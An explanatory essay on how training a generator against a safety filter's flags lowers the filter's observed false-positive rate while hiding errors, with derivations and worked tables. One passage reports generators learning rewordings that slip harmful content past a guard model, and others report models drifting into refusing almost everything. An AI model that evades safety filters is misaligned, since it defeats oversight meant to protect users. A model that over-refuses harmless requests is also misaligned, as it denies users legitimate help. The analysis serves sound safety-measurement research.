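# How a model's self-censorship hides the false positives of its safety filter

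## What a safety filter's false-positive rate is measured on

Many AI products that write text or make images pair a generator, which produces the answer, with a separate safety filter. The filter, usually a smaller classifier, reads the request, the answer or both and blocks what it scores as harmful. Its false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless items that it flags. Developers care about this rate because each false positive can mean a legitimate user is turned away. But the generator produces much of the text used to measure the rate. If training has taught the generator to avoid content that the filter would flag, the measured rate can fall even though the filter has not changed.

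Suppose a student asks a chatbot why the label on a bottle of bleach warns against mixing it with an acidic toilet cleaner. A full answer names the gas that forms, gives the reaction and explains what the gas does to the lungs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), an Anthropic paper on filters against weapons-related misuse, lists high-school chemistry and household chemical properties among the things a filter should let through. Suppose the chatbot's filter is slightly too strict and would block the full answer anyway. If the generator wrote that answer, the block would be a false positive, which a complaint or an audit might reveal. But training has penalised the generator for many such answers, so it writes that some cleaning products react dangerously and that the student should follow the label. The filter passes this. The log shows a harmless answer correctly let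 through, and nobody records an error, although the filter would still block the full answer.

Self-censorship, in this sense, is a generator's learned tendency to refuse, soften or leave out content that a filter would flag, harmful or not.

### The pipeline

A request first goes through an input filter. If it passes, the generator writes an answer, an output filter checks it, and whatever passes goes to the user. Sharma and colleagues built such a system with two fine-tuned language models as the filters (language models used this way are also called guard models). Their output filter updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and stops the answer as soon as the score crosses a threshold. What happens next varies by product. With Claude Fable 5, the user gets a notice and a less capable model takes over the request, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

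An output filter checks only what the generator writes, so any change in the generator's habits immediately changes the filter's inputs. An input filter checks what users send, which the generator can affect only indirectly. Users who keep getting vague answers or block notices will reword their questions or ask elsewhere, so over time the input filter receives the requests they have learned to send. This effect is slower and probably weaker, since it depends on users noticing and adapting. In a long conversation, the generator can also affect the input filter directly, because the text passed to the filter may include the generator's earlier answers.

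Newer designs tie the filter more closely to the generator. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the request because some disguised answers look harmless on their own. The paper's production system adds a linear probe, a classifier that uses very little compute and takes the generator's internal activations as input instead of its text. Testing such a probe on another model's writing requires choosing whose activations to use. One workable choice is to run the deployed generator over the other model's text and use its activations.

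### Flags and errors

Suppose an output filter reads 10,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the filter flags, rightly or wrongly, here 179 in 10,000, or 1.79%. The FPR is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 99 in 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 in 179, or about 45%. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter flags, here 80%.

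A flag rate blends the filter's successes with its mistakes. If p is the share of traffic that is harmful, then

flag rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR.

If the number of harmful answers doubles to 200 and recall stays at 80%, the filter correctly flags 160 of them. If the flag rate is still 1.79%, only 19 of the 9,800 harmless answers are flagged, so the FPR is about 0.2%. With no harmful answers, the same flag rate would mean an FPR of 1.79%. The flag rate alone therefore doesn't determine the FPR, but the FPR can't exceed the flag rate divided by (1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are harmful. When harmful answers are rare, this upper bound is close to the actual FPR.

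Developers tend to publish flag rates because flags are easy to count, while measuring an FPR requires someone to decide which items were harmless, which rarely happens promptly in production. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) points out that a classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% gives no error signal until true labels arrive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore report the proportion of queries refused, measured in a shadow deployment, where the filter ran on live traffic and recorded its verdicts without blocking anything. They treat a drop in that proportion as a drop in false positives. This is reasonable given the cap, but the cap holds for the traffic they measured, with answers from the generator they deployed.

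### Which harmless items?

It is tempting to think of the FPR as the one number here that belongs to the filter alone. Precision and the flag rate plainly move with the amount of harmful traffic. The FPR conditions on harmlessness, so that amount drops out. What does not drop out is the mix within the harmless items. A thousand recipes and a thousand toxicology lectures may all be harmless, and few filters will flag them equally often. The notation should therefore carry two arguments, a filter F and a distribution D of items:

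FPR(F, D) = P(F flags y | y is harmless), with y drawn from D.

*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines the false-positive rate (FPR) as the probability that the filter rejects an output given that the output is safe. In the paper's tests, the guarded model writes every output, so the FPR depends on the model as well as the filter. The paper presents the filter as separate from the generating process so that its effects can be evaluated independently of the model's behavior, but this separation holds only for the filter's decision rule.

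The choice of D can greatly change the measured false-positive rate. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the automated evaluators flagged 37.9% of safe responses. Those responses came from adversarial prompts and often had encoded or other unusual formats, which human annotators also find harder to assess, so the figure is a poor guide to the rate on ordinary chat. The rate can also depend on where the text comes from. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that safety judges validated on one model's outputs lose accuracy on another's, and *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) attributes some of the flags raised by Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, to harmless answers that engage with a topic where earlier answers flatly refused.

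A false-positive rate also needs a stated standard for what counts as harmless. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". But when Anthropic relaunched Fable 5, it explained that it intentionally sets the filters to block some requests it knows are likely benign, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Read literally, the system card's wording excludes blocks inside that margin from the false positives. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) counts very low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. The same filter can therefore have two quite different FPRs on the same traffic, depending on the standard used.

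Requests and answers also need separate labels. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models from Alibaba, labels an input by whether it raises a harmful topic or tries to draw out an unsafe answer, and an output by whether it delivers harmful content. A refusal to give bomb-making instructions is therefore a harmless output, even though the request was a harmful input. The report also finds that test sets disagree more about requests than about answers. It suggests that some test sets label borderline requests as safe on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others label them as unsafe.

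### Observed and reference FPR

A filter's false-positive rate (FPR) depends on the distribution of text it is measured on, so any claim about its "true" rate needs to specify that distribution. The observed FPR is the filter's rate on the deployed generator's outputs. The reference FPR is the rate of the same filter, at the same threshold, on the outputs of a reference generator that has not been trained to avoid flags and is given the same requests. Suppressed harmless answers are harmless answers that the filter would have flagged but that the deployed generator no longer writes. They are included in the reference rate but not the observed rate, so the two rates can diverge even if the filter doesn't change. If a filter reads only requests, the two rates are equal by construction, and the generator can affect them only by changing the requests themselves.

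The usual candidate for a reference generator is a helpful-only model, which Sharma and colleagues describe as optimised for helpfulness without training for harmlessness. A developer can build one from the same underlying model as the deployed generator, so that knowledge and fluency roughly match, and it will write the full answer about bleach. Sharma and colleagues set some precedent by using helpful-only answers as the yardstick for how much forbidden detail an attacker had extracted. However, they were measuring harm, and an FPR has to be measured on the model's harmless answers.

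Using a helpful-only model as the reference is still open to dispute. It will answer some borderline requests harmfully where the deployed model would have given a harmless partial answer, so the two sets of harmless items come from somewhat different requests. Its style may also differ, and filters react to style. It includes some material that a sensible deployed model would leave out for reasons unrelated to any filter, such as brevity. Sharma and colleagues used a helpful-only model to write much of the text they trained their filters on, so a filter of that kind may do better on helpful-only prose than on equally frank prose from elsewhere, which could make its FPR look too low. These problems don't seem fatal, but they mean that a reference FPR is a comparison against a named model, and that a different reference, such as a model before safety training or human experts, could give a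 different number.

Switching the filter off does not produce a reference generator, because the model keeps whatever caution training put into its weights. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ in the safeguards around them, so both have that caution. The system card treats the helpful-only version as a further variant. A similar problem affects FPR limits that developers set relative to an unguarded system. Sharma and colleagues tuned their thresholds so that, on one set of real conversations, the full system's FPR rose by at most 0.5% over the same model without filters. If the model itself refuses a harmless request, the refusal counts against both systems and cancels out of the difference, whether or not the filter would have blocked a proper answer.

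### Refusal, softening and omission

Self-censorship is easiest to notice when the generator refuses outright. Automatic tools can count refusals, and Qwen3Guard's output includes a line for whether an answer is a refusal.

Softening is harder to catch. The generator answers, but too generally to trigger the filter. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI deliberately trains this behavior, allowing three kinds of response: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The paper gives the example of a request for the electrical specifications needed to ignite a pyrotechnic composition from a distance, which could be benign because fireworks use the same material. OpenAI's older model o3 gave the full calculation. GPT-5 declined to give specifics, pointed to professional standards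 and manufacturers' data sheets, and offered a circuit template without numbers. OpenAI regards the detailed answer as unsafe, so the example doesn't prove that a false positive was suppressed, but a licensed technician loses the same information either way.

When a model omits something, its answer keeps the normal level of detail but lacks one element. The bleach answer, for example, might explain everything except the reaction. A refusal counter won't register the omission, and a human reader will also miss it unless they know what a complete answer contains.

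Models have probably been shifting towards the less visible of these forms. *ALTSTEER* (2026) summarises recent work on training models to give explanations and safer alternatives rather than bare refusals. This is mostly good for users, but it makes a low refusal rate weaker evidence than it used to be that a generator answers freely.

### Where the habit comes from

The most direct cause of self-censorship is training on the filter's own verdicts. In one experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a 4-billion-parameter model received a reward of 1 when the guard model labelled both its reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. In the mode without visible reasoning, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the test prompts deserved a refusal, since 2,000 were harmful and only 210 benign. But if the rate covers the whole set, the model refused all but about 75 prompts,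 so it must have refused at least 135 of the benign ones. A second reward added a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing. Refusals then fell to 5.3%, while a separate guard model, WildGuard, rated 98.1% of the answers safe, up from 64.7% before any of this training. Because nine-tenths of the test prompts were harmful, these results suggest that the model had moved from refusing to softening and redirecting. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) also takes its safety reward from Qwen3Guard, and adds a bonus for complying with sensitive but answerable prompts.

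A generator can also learn to avoid flags without any contact with the filter, from human ratings or a written policy. Yuan and colleagues multiply a helpfulness score by a score for compliance with OpenAI's content policy, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer with helpfulness 0.9 and a borderline compliance score of 0.5 earns 0.45, while a vaguer answer with helpfulness 0.6 and full compliance earns 0.6, so training favours the vaguer one. If the deployed filter follows a similar policy, the generator will have learned to avoid much of the text that the filter misjudges. The match is probably looser than under direct training, because the reward doesn't reflect the filter's idiosyncratic errors, such as wrongly flagging a particular word.

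The remaining cause is filtered training data. Yuan and colleagues use a judge model to remove unsafe answers from fine-tuning examples, and Anthropic lists classification among the methods it used to clean and filter training data. If such a filter wrongly discards harmless chemistry, the generator has fewer full answers to imitate, and if this happens early enough in training, it may not learn the material at all. This also affects the reference FPR, because a helpful-only model built on the same filtered text has the same gaps. Both rates then omit the safety filter's errors on the missing material.

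## Theory: how training against flags removes a filter's errors from view

When a developer trains a generator with rewards, a known formula predicts how often the finished model will write a given text, based on how often the starting model wrote it and how training scored it. If the score is a filter's verdict, harmless answers that the filter wrongly flags become rarer by the same factor as harmful answers that it rightly flags. The filter's mistakes on those harmless answers then disappear from its record.

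### The standard solution

Take a single request x. The starting model writes answer y with probability π₀(y | x), and the model in training writes it with probability π(y | x). Training gives each answer a reward r(x, y). A model that maximised the reward alone would end up repeating its highest-scoring answer, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

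Here E is the average over the answers that π writes. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π₀) over the same answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized, so when β is small, maximizing the reward can move the model far from where it started.

As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show, the model that maximises this objective is

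π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one substitution. Written in terms of π*, the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). Its first term doesn't depend on π, and its second term vanishes only when π equals π*. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) gives the same solution for rewards learned from human preferences and for rewards from automatic checks, so it doesn't matter for the formula where the reward comes from.

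Now let the reward come from a safety filter: −c if the filter flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Writing λ for c/β gives

- flagged answers: π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(−λ) / Z(x)
- unflagged answers: π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) / Z(x).

If the penalty c is 2.3 times β, then exp(−λ) is about 0.1, and every flagged answer becomes ten times less likely relative to the unflagged answers to the same request. The formula has no term for harm, so the penalty reduces the relative likelihood of the full answer about bleach and toilet cleaner by the same factor as that of real weapon instructions, if the filter flags both.

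The observed FPR follows directly. Let a be the share of the starting model's harmless answers that the filter flags. After training, the flagged ones carry weight a × exp(−λ), the unflagged ones carry weight 1 − a, and Z(x) cancels:

observed FPR = a × exp(−λ) / (1 − a + a × exp(−λ)).

If a is 5% and exp(−λ) is 0.1, the observed FPR is 0.52%. When a is small, the denominator is close to 1, so the observed FPR is close to a × exp(−λ). Training changes neither the filter nor the starting model, which serves here as the reference generator, so the reference FPR stays at 5%.

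This result is exact for one request. Over mixed traffic, the fall also depends on whether the generator has unflagged answers to move to. On a request where the filter flags 99% of the starting model's answers, a tenfold reduction in the odds of a flag still leaves 91% of the new answers flagged. If all of a filter's false positives came from requests like that, the observed FPR would only fall from 5% to about 4.6%. A heavier penalty would lower it further.

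### Where the probability goes

The formula also describes what the generator writes instead. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that with yes/no rewards, the solution approaches the "filtered model" as β approaches zero. This is the starting model with the disallowed outputs removed and all the others kept in their original proportions. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word but may otherwise behave as before. A generator trained this way against a safety filter would censor itself about as mildly as possible. It would still answer the bleach question in any of the ways it used to, except those the filter flags.

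Real training may not reach the filtered distribution. Dymetman argues that when a model can't represent that distribution exactly and β is small, the version that avoids disallowed outputs most completely scores best, however little variety it keeps. The paper illustrates this with a toy problem that has five possible outputs, three of them allowed. One candidate model stays close to the filtered distribution and produces allowed outputs 93% of the time. Another puts 88% of its probability on a single allowed output and produces allowed outputs 98% of the time. For small enough β, the repetitive model scores better on the training objective. Some recent training recipes drop the drift penalty altogether, so a varied model has no advantage under the objective over one that gives the same safe answer every time.

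In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the refusal rate jumped to 96.6% under the safety-only reward, which may be a collapse of this kind. Whether the generator collapses or reaches the filtered model has little effect on the observed FPR, since the flagged harmless answers disappear either way. It matters a lot to the user, who gets a refusal if the generator collapses and an ordinary unflagged answer if it reaches the filtered model.

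Adding a reward for helpfulness affects what the generator writes in place of flagged answers more than it affects whether the generator avoids them. In the hybrid reward from the same report, an answer that the guard model flags as unsafe scores at most −10, a refusal scores at most −5, and any other answer gets its helpfulness score. A harmless answer that the guard model wrongly flags therefore scores at most −10, however helpful it is. The generator scores higher by refusing, and usually higher still by giving a vaguer answer that the guard model passes.

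### One filter, three kinds of training

The numbers in this example are made up. A generator writes 10,000 answers, of which 200 are harmful and 9,800 harmless. The filter flags 180 of the harmful answers and 490 of the harmless ones, so its false positive rate is 5%, its precision is 27% and its recall is 90%. The developer then trains the generator in one of three ways. In each case the filter stays the same, and unflagged harmless answers replace whatever the generator stops writing.

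In Case A, training penalises actual harm, as a perfect human grader would, and removes 90% of the harmful answers. In Case B, training penalises the filter's own flags and removes 90% of the flagged answers. In Case C, training uses a different but related filter. The two filters agree on most harmful answers but share fewer of their mistakes, so training removes 90% of the harmful answers that the deployed filter flags and only half of the harmless answers it flags.

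| | Before training | Case A: actual harm | Case B: the filter's flags | Case C: a related filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 180 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Harmful, missed | 20 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Harmless, flagged | 490 | 490 | 49 | 245 |
| Harmless, passed | 9,310 | 9,490 | 9,913 | 9,717 |
| Flag rate | 6.7% | 5.1% | 0.67% | 2.6% |
| Observed FPR | 5% | 4.9% | 0.49% | 2.5% |
| Precision | 27% | 3.5% | 27% | 6.8% |
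| Recall | 90% | 90% | 47% | 47% |
| Reference FPR | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Suppressed harmless answers | 0 | 0 | 441 | 245 |

(In the formula, exp(−λ) is a factor relative to unflagged answers. Applying it exactly with a value of 0.1, as though all the traffic came from one request, would leave 71 flagged answers in Case B instead of 67, and an FPR of 0.52%.)

Training against actual harm reduces harmful answers at the same rate whether or not the filter catches them, so recall doesn't change. The FPR drops slightly because the 180 replacement answers add to the harmless total. Precision falls sharply because the filter still wrongly flags 490 harmless answers but now correctly flags only 18 harmful ones.

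Training against flags reduces harmful and harmless flagged answers by the same proportion, so precision stays at 27%. The false positive rate falls about tenfold. Recall drops to 47% because training doesn't penalize the 20 harmful answers that the filter misses, and these now make up more than half of the remaining harmful answers.

These figures could badly mislead a developer who used them to judge the filter. In Case A, training only removed harm, yet the filter is now wrong in 490 of its 508 flags and looks ready for replacement. In Case B, the filter's FPR looks excellent, although the generator has stopped giving 441 harmless answers.

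Case C mixes the two patterns. The observed FPR halves while precision falls by three-quarters, because the related filter agrees with the deployed filter's correct flags more often than with its mistakes. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar fall in precision. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that a classifier scored as likely toxic were false positives. How close Case C comes to Case B depends on how many errors the two filters share. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2025), a paper on training generators to work with their filters, lists training with one classifier and deploying with another as an open problem. The 47% recall in Case C also assumes that the related filter misses the same 20 harmful answers as the deployed filter. If it caught half of them and training removed those completely, recall would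 be 64%.

Case B's drop in recall has some experimental support. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained two language models against a commercial safety judge and tracked the harm that the judge confidently passed. When the judge's probability served as the reward, this missed harm fell in every run, but in most runs it fell more slowly than the harm the judge detected, so its share of the remaining harm grew. This is milder than Case B because training also reduced the missed harm.

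When the researchers replaced the judge's probability with a yes/no verdict for one of the models, the amount of missed harm rose. The formula allows for this too, because harmful answers that the filter misses gain probability along with every other unflagged answer. Suppose the starting model's answers to one request are 90% harmful and flagged, 5% harmful and missed, and 5% refusals. Cutting the weight of the flagged answers tenfold and rescaling the shares to total 100% raises the missed ones from 5% to 26%. The size of the experimental effect is uncertain, because human annotators judged most of the apparent misses they checked to be harmless.

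### Lost answers

The three cases share one total. Count as lost every harmless answer that the reference generator would have written and that the user doesn't receive. Then

harmless answers lost = harmless answers suppressed + harmless answers blocked.

In Case A the generator suppresses no harmless answers and the filter blocks 490. In Case B the generator suppresses 441 and the filter blocks 49. In Case C each accounts for 245. The total is always 490, which is the reference FPR multiplied by the original 9,800 harmless answers. If training affects only answers that the deployed filter would have flagged, it can move losses from the filter to the generator but can't reduce the total.

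In Case C, users can lose more than 490 harmless answers. A related filter makes mistakes of its own, so training against it also suppresses harmless answers that the deployed filter would have passed. If it wrongly flags 300 such answers and training removes 90% of them, users lose another 270. Neither the observed nor the reference FPR of the deployed filter would reveal this loss, because the deployed filter would not have flagged those answers. The loss comes from the training signal, and finding it requires comparing the generator's answers directly with those of the reference generator.

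The count also weights every lost answer equally, even though a user who gets a general warning instead of a full explanation has lost less than one who gets a refusal. A refusal may still be better than a vague answer when the user doesn't know a fuller one was possible, since a blocked user at least knows to look elsewhere.

### Tightening the threshold

So far the filter has stayed fixed, and training has only hidden errors that already existed. By the same arithmetic, the number of hidden errors can also grow. Suppose an operator accepts a flag rate of 6.7% of traffic, perhaps because users tolerated it or a review team could handle it. After the training in Case B, the rate is 0.67%. The operator seems to have room for a stricter filter and lowers the filter's score threshold until the rate returns to 6.7%.

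This requires 603 more flags. At most 20 of them can be correct, since only 20 harmful answers were getting through. Suppose none are correct, and the generator's replacement answers are mostly refusals, which score too low for any reasonable threshold to flag. The 603 new flags then fall on harmless answers that the filter used to pass. The reference generator writes these answers too, so the stricter filter wrongly flags 490 + 603 = 1,093 of its 9,800 harmless answers. The reference FPR has risen from 5% to 11.2%, while the flag rate is the same as before the training. If all 20 missed harmful answers were among the new flags, the reference FPR would be 10.9%.

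An operator who watches the observed FPR instead is only somewhat better protected. Holding it at 5% permits 449 new false positives in the Case B traffic, which raise the reference FPR to 9.6%. The protection from a cap on added false positives, like the one Sharma and colleagues set, depends on how freely the generator answered in the conversations used for tuning.

The process can repeat. If the developer trains the generator against the stricter filter and again removes 90% of the flagged answers, the flag rate drops back to 0.67%, and the operator can tighten the filter once more. Under the same assumptions, the reference FPR after this second round is 17.3%, though the flag rate has never exceeded 6.7%.

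The strength of the effect depends mainly on how the filter scores the replacement answers. Ball and Haupt argue that training a generator to avoid rejection often produces answers that are just safe enough to pass. A lower threshold would then catch these borderline replacements first. Users would see more blocks, but the reference FPR might rise very little, because the new flags would fall mostly on text that the reference generator seldom writes. If the replacements are refusals or very general answers, the effect keeps its full strength. A mixture seems likely in practice, which puts the reference FPR between 5% and 11.2% after one round of the example.

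Ball and Haupt expect training against rejection to increase false positives as well as missed harm, which can also be reconciled with the derivation. While the filter and threshold stay fixed, a harmless answer just below the cutoff is not a false positive, and the observed FPR falls as the formula says. But that answer becomes a false positive if a filter update, a lower threshold or a small change in the text puts its score above the cutoff. The low observed FPR would therefore be accurate for the current setup but could rise after any of these changes.

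*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general framework for systems whose predictions change the data they later face. It defines decoupled risk as the loss of one model on the data that arise when a different model is in use. In these terms, the observed FPR is a filter's error on the text that arises once the generator has trained against it, and the reference FPR is the same filter's error on the text that arises when no generator has trained against any filter. The paper calls a model performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that arise from the stable model's own use. A stable model needn't be the best one overall. In the paper's toy example of a coin whose bias responds to the forecast, the stable forecast and the best forecast coincide only when the forecast has no influence.

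An operator who keeps retuning a filter on its own sanitized traffic is, at best, searching for a stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and best points lie close together when the loss is smooth enough and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but a count of flags above a threshold is neither. Even the best model by their definition would be no safeguard, because that definition also measures each model on the data that results from using it. For example, a filter that led the generator to stop writing about chemistry altogether would make no errors on chemistry.

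### Uneven and partial suppression

The example assumed a uniform tenfold reduction. Any positive penalty lowers the observed FPR, and a larger penalty lowers it more. The observed FPR is 2.5% if training on flags removes half of the flagged answers, and 0.05% if it removes 99%.

It is less safe to assume that suppression is equally strong on every request. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the case of GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of answers to each request and scores each one relative to the group. For yes/no rewards, and assuming that the model can represent any distribution, each round sets the odds of failure to the starting model's odds times

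exp(−1 / (β √(p(1 − p) + ε))),

where p is the success rate on that request in the previous round and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If success means avoiding a flag, the exponent is about −2/β on a request where the filter flags half the answers, and about −7/β where it flags 2%. The pressure is therefore strongest on requests whose answers the filter rarely flags, and many false positives probably come from requests like these, since most answers to an ordinary question pass.

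Sampling limits this effect when flags are rare. If each answer in a group of eight has a 2% chance of being flagged, there is an 85% chance that none is. All eight then receive the same reward, and the generator learns nothing from that request in that round. Lee and colleagues found that most groups for harmful prompts provided no training signal for this reason, and that this happened more often with yes/no rewards than with probabilities. The formula describes the result of unlimited training, and a short run may stop well before reaching it for rare flags.

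The solution also applies only to requests that appear in training. For its safety experiments, the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* took all its training prompts from the harmful categories of a public dataset and discarded any prompt whose eight sampled answers were all safe or all unsafe. If a model trained this way becomes more guarded about harmless questions on household chemicals, it has generalized from harmful requests to harmless ones. The formula doesn't describe how far this generalization extends, so it would take experiments to find out how much of a filter's FPR on ordinary traffic this kind of training would hide.

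### Rewording

The formula treats each complete text as a separate item, so two wordings of the same explanation count as different answers. If the filter flags one and passes the other, training shifts probability to the one that passes, and the user loses nothing if both contain the same information. In Case B, if 141 of the 441 suppressed answers were reworded with their content intact, only 300 of them would be lost, and the total number of lost answers would fall from 490 to 349.

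*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018), which studies people who adapt to the rules that classify them, defines social burden as the average minimum cost to deserving people of getting a favourable decision. For a harmless answer, the equivalent is the least content it must give up to pass the filter. If the filter flags one alarming word, the burden is close to zero. If it flags any description of the reaction between bleach and acid, no rewording will help, and the answer must leave out what the student asked about. The paper also identifies a trade-off between the classifier's accuracy and the burden on individuals, similar to the one an operator faces when choosing the filter's threshold.

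The measure describes the cheapest change, though, and a generator may not find it. A refusal passes every time and requires no search.

Rewording can also get harmful content past a filter. When Lee and colleagues used an open guard model as the reward, missed harm rose according to one of their two judges but not the other. Most of the answers behind that rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. No human checked these answers, so the finding is tentative. But a generator that has learned to keep harmless content while avoiding a filter's triggers has a skill that would also help it keep harmful content, so an operator can't assume that this kind of self-censorship has no downside.

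### When the fall is a real gain

The main objection to calling all this an illusion is that training may teach the generator where the line between safe and unsafe really lies. The safe-completion training that Yuan and colleagues describe aims to do this. Each category of request has its own written specification of what counts as unsafe, and the penalty grows with the severity of the violation. If the specification is sound and the grader applies it correctly, a harmless answer receives no penalty, even if the deployed filter would flag it.

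But such a generator would be in Case A, where the observed FPR hardly changes. A model that has learned only to avoid harm still writes all the harmless answers that the filter wrongly blocks. So if the observed FPR falls a lot while the filter, threshold and requests stay the same, the generator must also have changed its harmless answers. The fall is an improvement only if the new answers serve users as well as the old ones did.

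Training against flags sometimes removes only text that the user didn't need. For example, a model may tend to add alarming details that nobody asked for, such as casualty figures in an answer about storing fertiliser. If it learns to leave them out, the filter passes the answer and the farmer still gets all the advice. In the accounting above, this counts as a suppressed harmless answer because the model no longer produces the original harmless text, but it would be odd to call that a loss.

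The labels may also have been wrong. If 200 of the 490 flagged answers labelled harmless were actually harmful, the filter's reference FPR would be 290 in 9,600, or 3.0%, and training would have correctly removed those 200. But correcting the labels lowers the reference FPR as well as the observed one, so mislabelling can't explain a wide gap between them. The room for mislabelling also varies with the filter. Lee and colleagues found that their commercial judge never flagged a benign answer with high confidence in one human-labelled test set. Training against confident flags from such a judge would suppress little harmless material.

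Ball and Haupt offer some evidence that training with a filter's score needn't leave users worse off. Their method rewards answers for scoring far from the filter's threshold on either side, so a confident flag earns as much reward as a confident pass. A language model rated the helpfulness of whatever text got past the filter on benign requests. In the version that used only the filter's score, these ratings stayed level or rose slightly for the three larger models, but fell from 3.14 to 1.24 for the smallest as it came to refuse almost everything.

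The results for the larger models are encouraging but not conclusive. Before training, the filter already gave confident scores to 99% or more of the answers to benign requests, so there were few borderline answers for training to remove. The reward also gives the model no incentive to avoid harmless answers that the filter confidently flags, whereas a plain penalty on flags would. The choice of filter mattered too, as overall helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with the same 7-billion-parameter generator and a weaker filter, ShieldGemma-2B.

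The observed FPR may still be the right number for someone running a product to watch. In Case B, users encounter 49 wrongful blocks instead of 490. But if the developer pairs the same filter with a new generator that hasn't had the training, the same requests will again lead to 490 wrongful blocks.

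## Theory: what deployment logs cannot reveal

Studying the deployed system's logs more carefully doesn't reveal these hidden errors. Even an unlimited log, in which experts have correctly labelled every answer as harmful or harmless, is compatible with very different values of the reference FPR.

### Two worlds with the same log

In an invented example, a chatbot receives 10,000 harmless requests. For 9,000 of them, the deployed generator writes the same answers as the reference generator would. The other 1,000 concern household chemicals, medicines and similar topics. For these, the reference generator would write full, harmless answers, but the deployed generator always writes vague ones. The filter flags 45 of the 9,000 shared answers and none of the vague ones, so the observed FPR is 45 in 10,000, or 0.45%.

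In World 1, the filter is accurate and would flag only 5 of the 1,000 full answers, so the reference FPR is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. In World 2, the filter is oversensitive to any mention of a toxic gas or a dose and would flag 800 of the 1,000 full answers, so the reference FPR is 845 in 10,000, or 8.45%.

The deployed generator behaves identically in both worlds and never writes the full answers, so the filter never checks them. The two logs therefore contain the same requests, answers, verdicts and labels. Any calculation that uses only the log must give the same result in both worlds and be wrong in at least one. More traffic doesn't solve this, because it only adds more of the same answers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) distinguishes this problem from sampling error, which shrinks as data accumulate.

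Knowing how the developer trained the generator would help distinguish the two worlds, but the deployment log doesn't contain that information. If the training used this filter's own decisions, World 2 is much more plausible, because in World 1 the filter would seldom have penalised the full answers. If the generator's caution came from a written policy, either world is possible.

### When only the label is missing

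Courts have a similar problem with bail. A judge's records show whether a defendant came back for trial only if the judge released that defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this difficulty its name. Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe, and the observed cases aren't a random sample. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) warns that accuracy computed from observed outcomes alone can overstate how well an algorithm performs.

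The error can be large. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes three models trained to predict from electrocardiograms which patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Hospitals had that outcome only for patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Among those patients, the models scored 0.740 to 0.770 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Among untested patients, they scored 0.381 to 0.478, worse than guessing. The study had to substitute major cardiac events within 30 days as the outcome for untested patients, which may explain part of the gap.

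Verification bias is the medical version of the same problem, and Begg and Greenes worked out a correction for it in 1983. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) gives an example with 1,000 patients, 900 of them healthy. A screening test wrongly flags 90 of the healthy patients, so its FPR is 10%. Doctors then give the definitive test to everyone who screened positive, but to only a tenth of those who screened negative. Of the patients this confirms as healthy, 90 had screened positive and 81 negative, so the FPR appears to be 90 in 171, or 53%.

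The Begg–Greenes correction scales the checked negatives up to represent all the negatives. Doctors checked 83 of the 830 negatives and found 81 healthy, which implies 810 healthy patients among all the negatives. The FPR is then 90 in 900, or 10%, which matches the true rate. The method assumes that, among patients with the same screening result, the decision to verify did not depend on whether they were ill. In a real study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, only 78 of whom had the definitive test, the correction lowered the estimated FPR from 35.0% to 5.6%.

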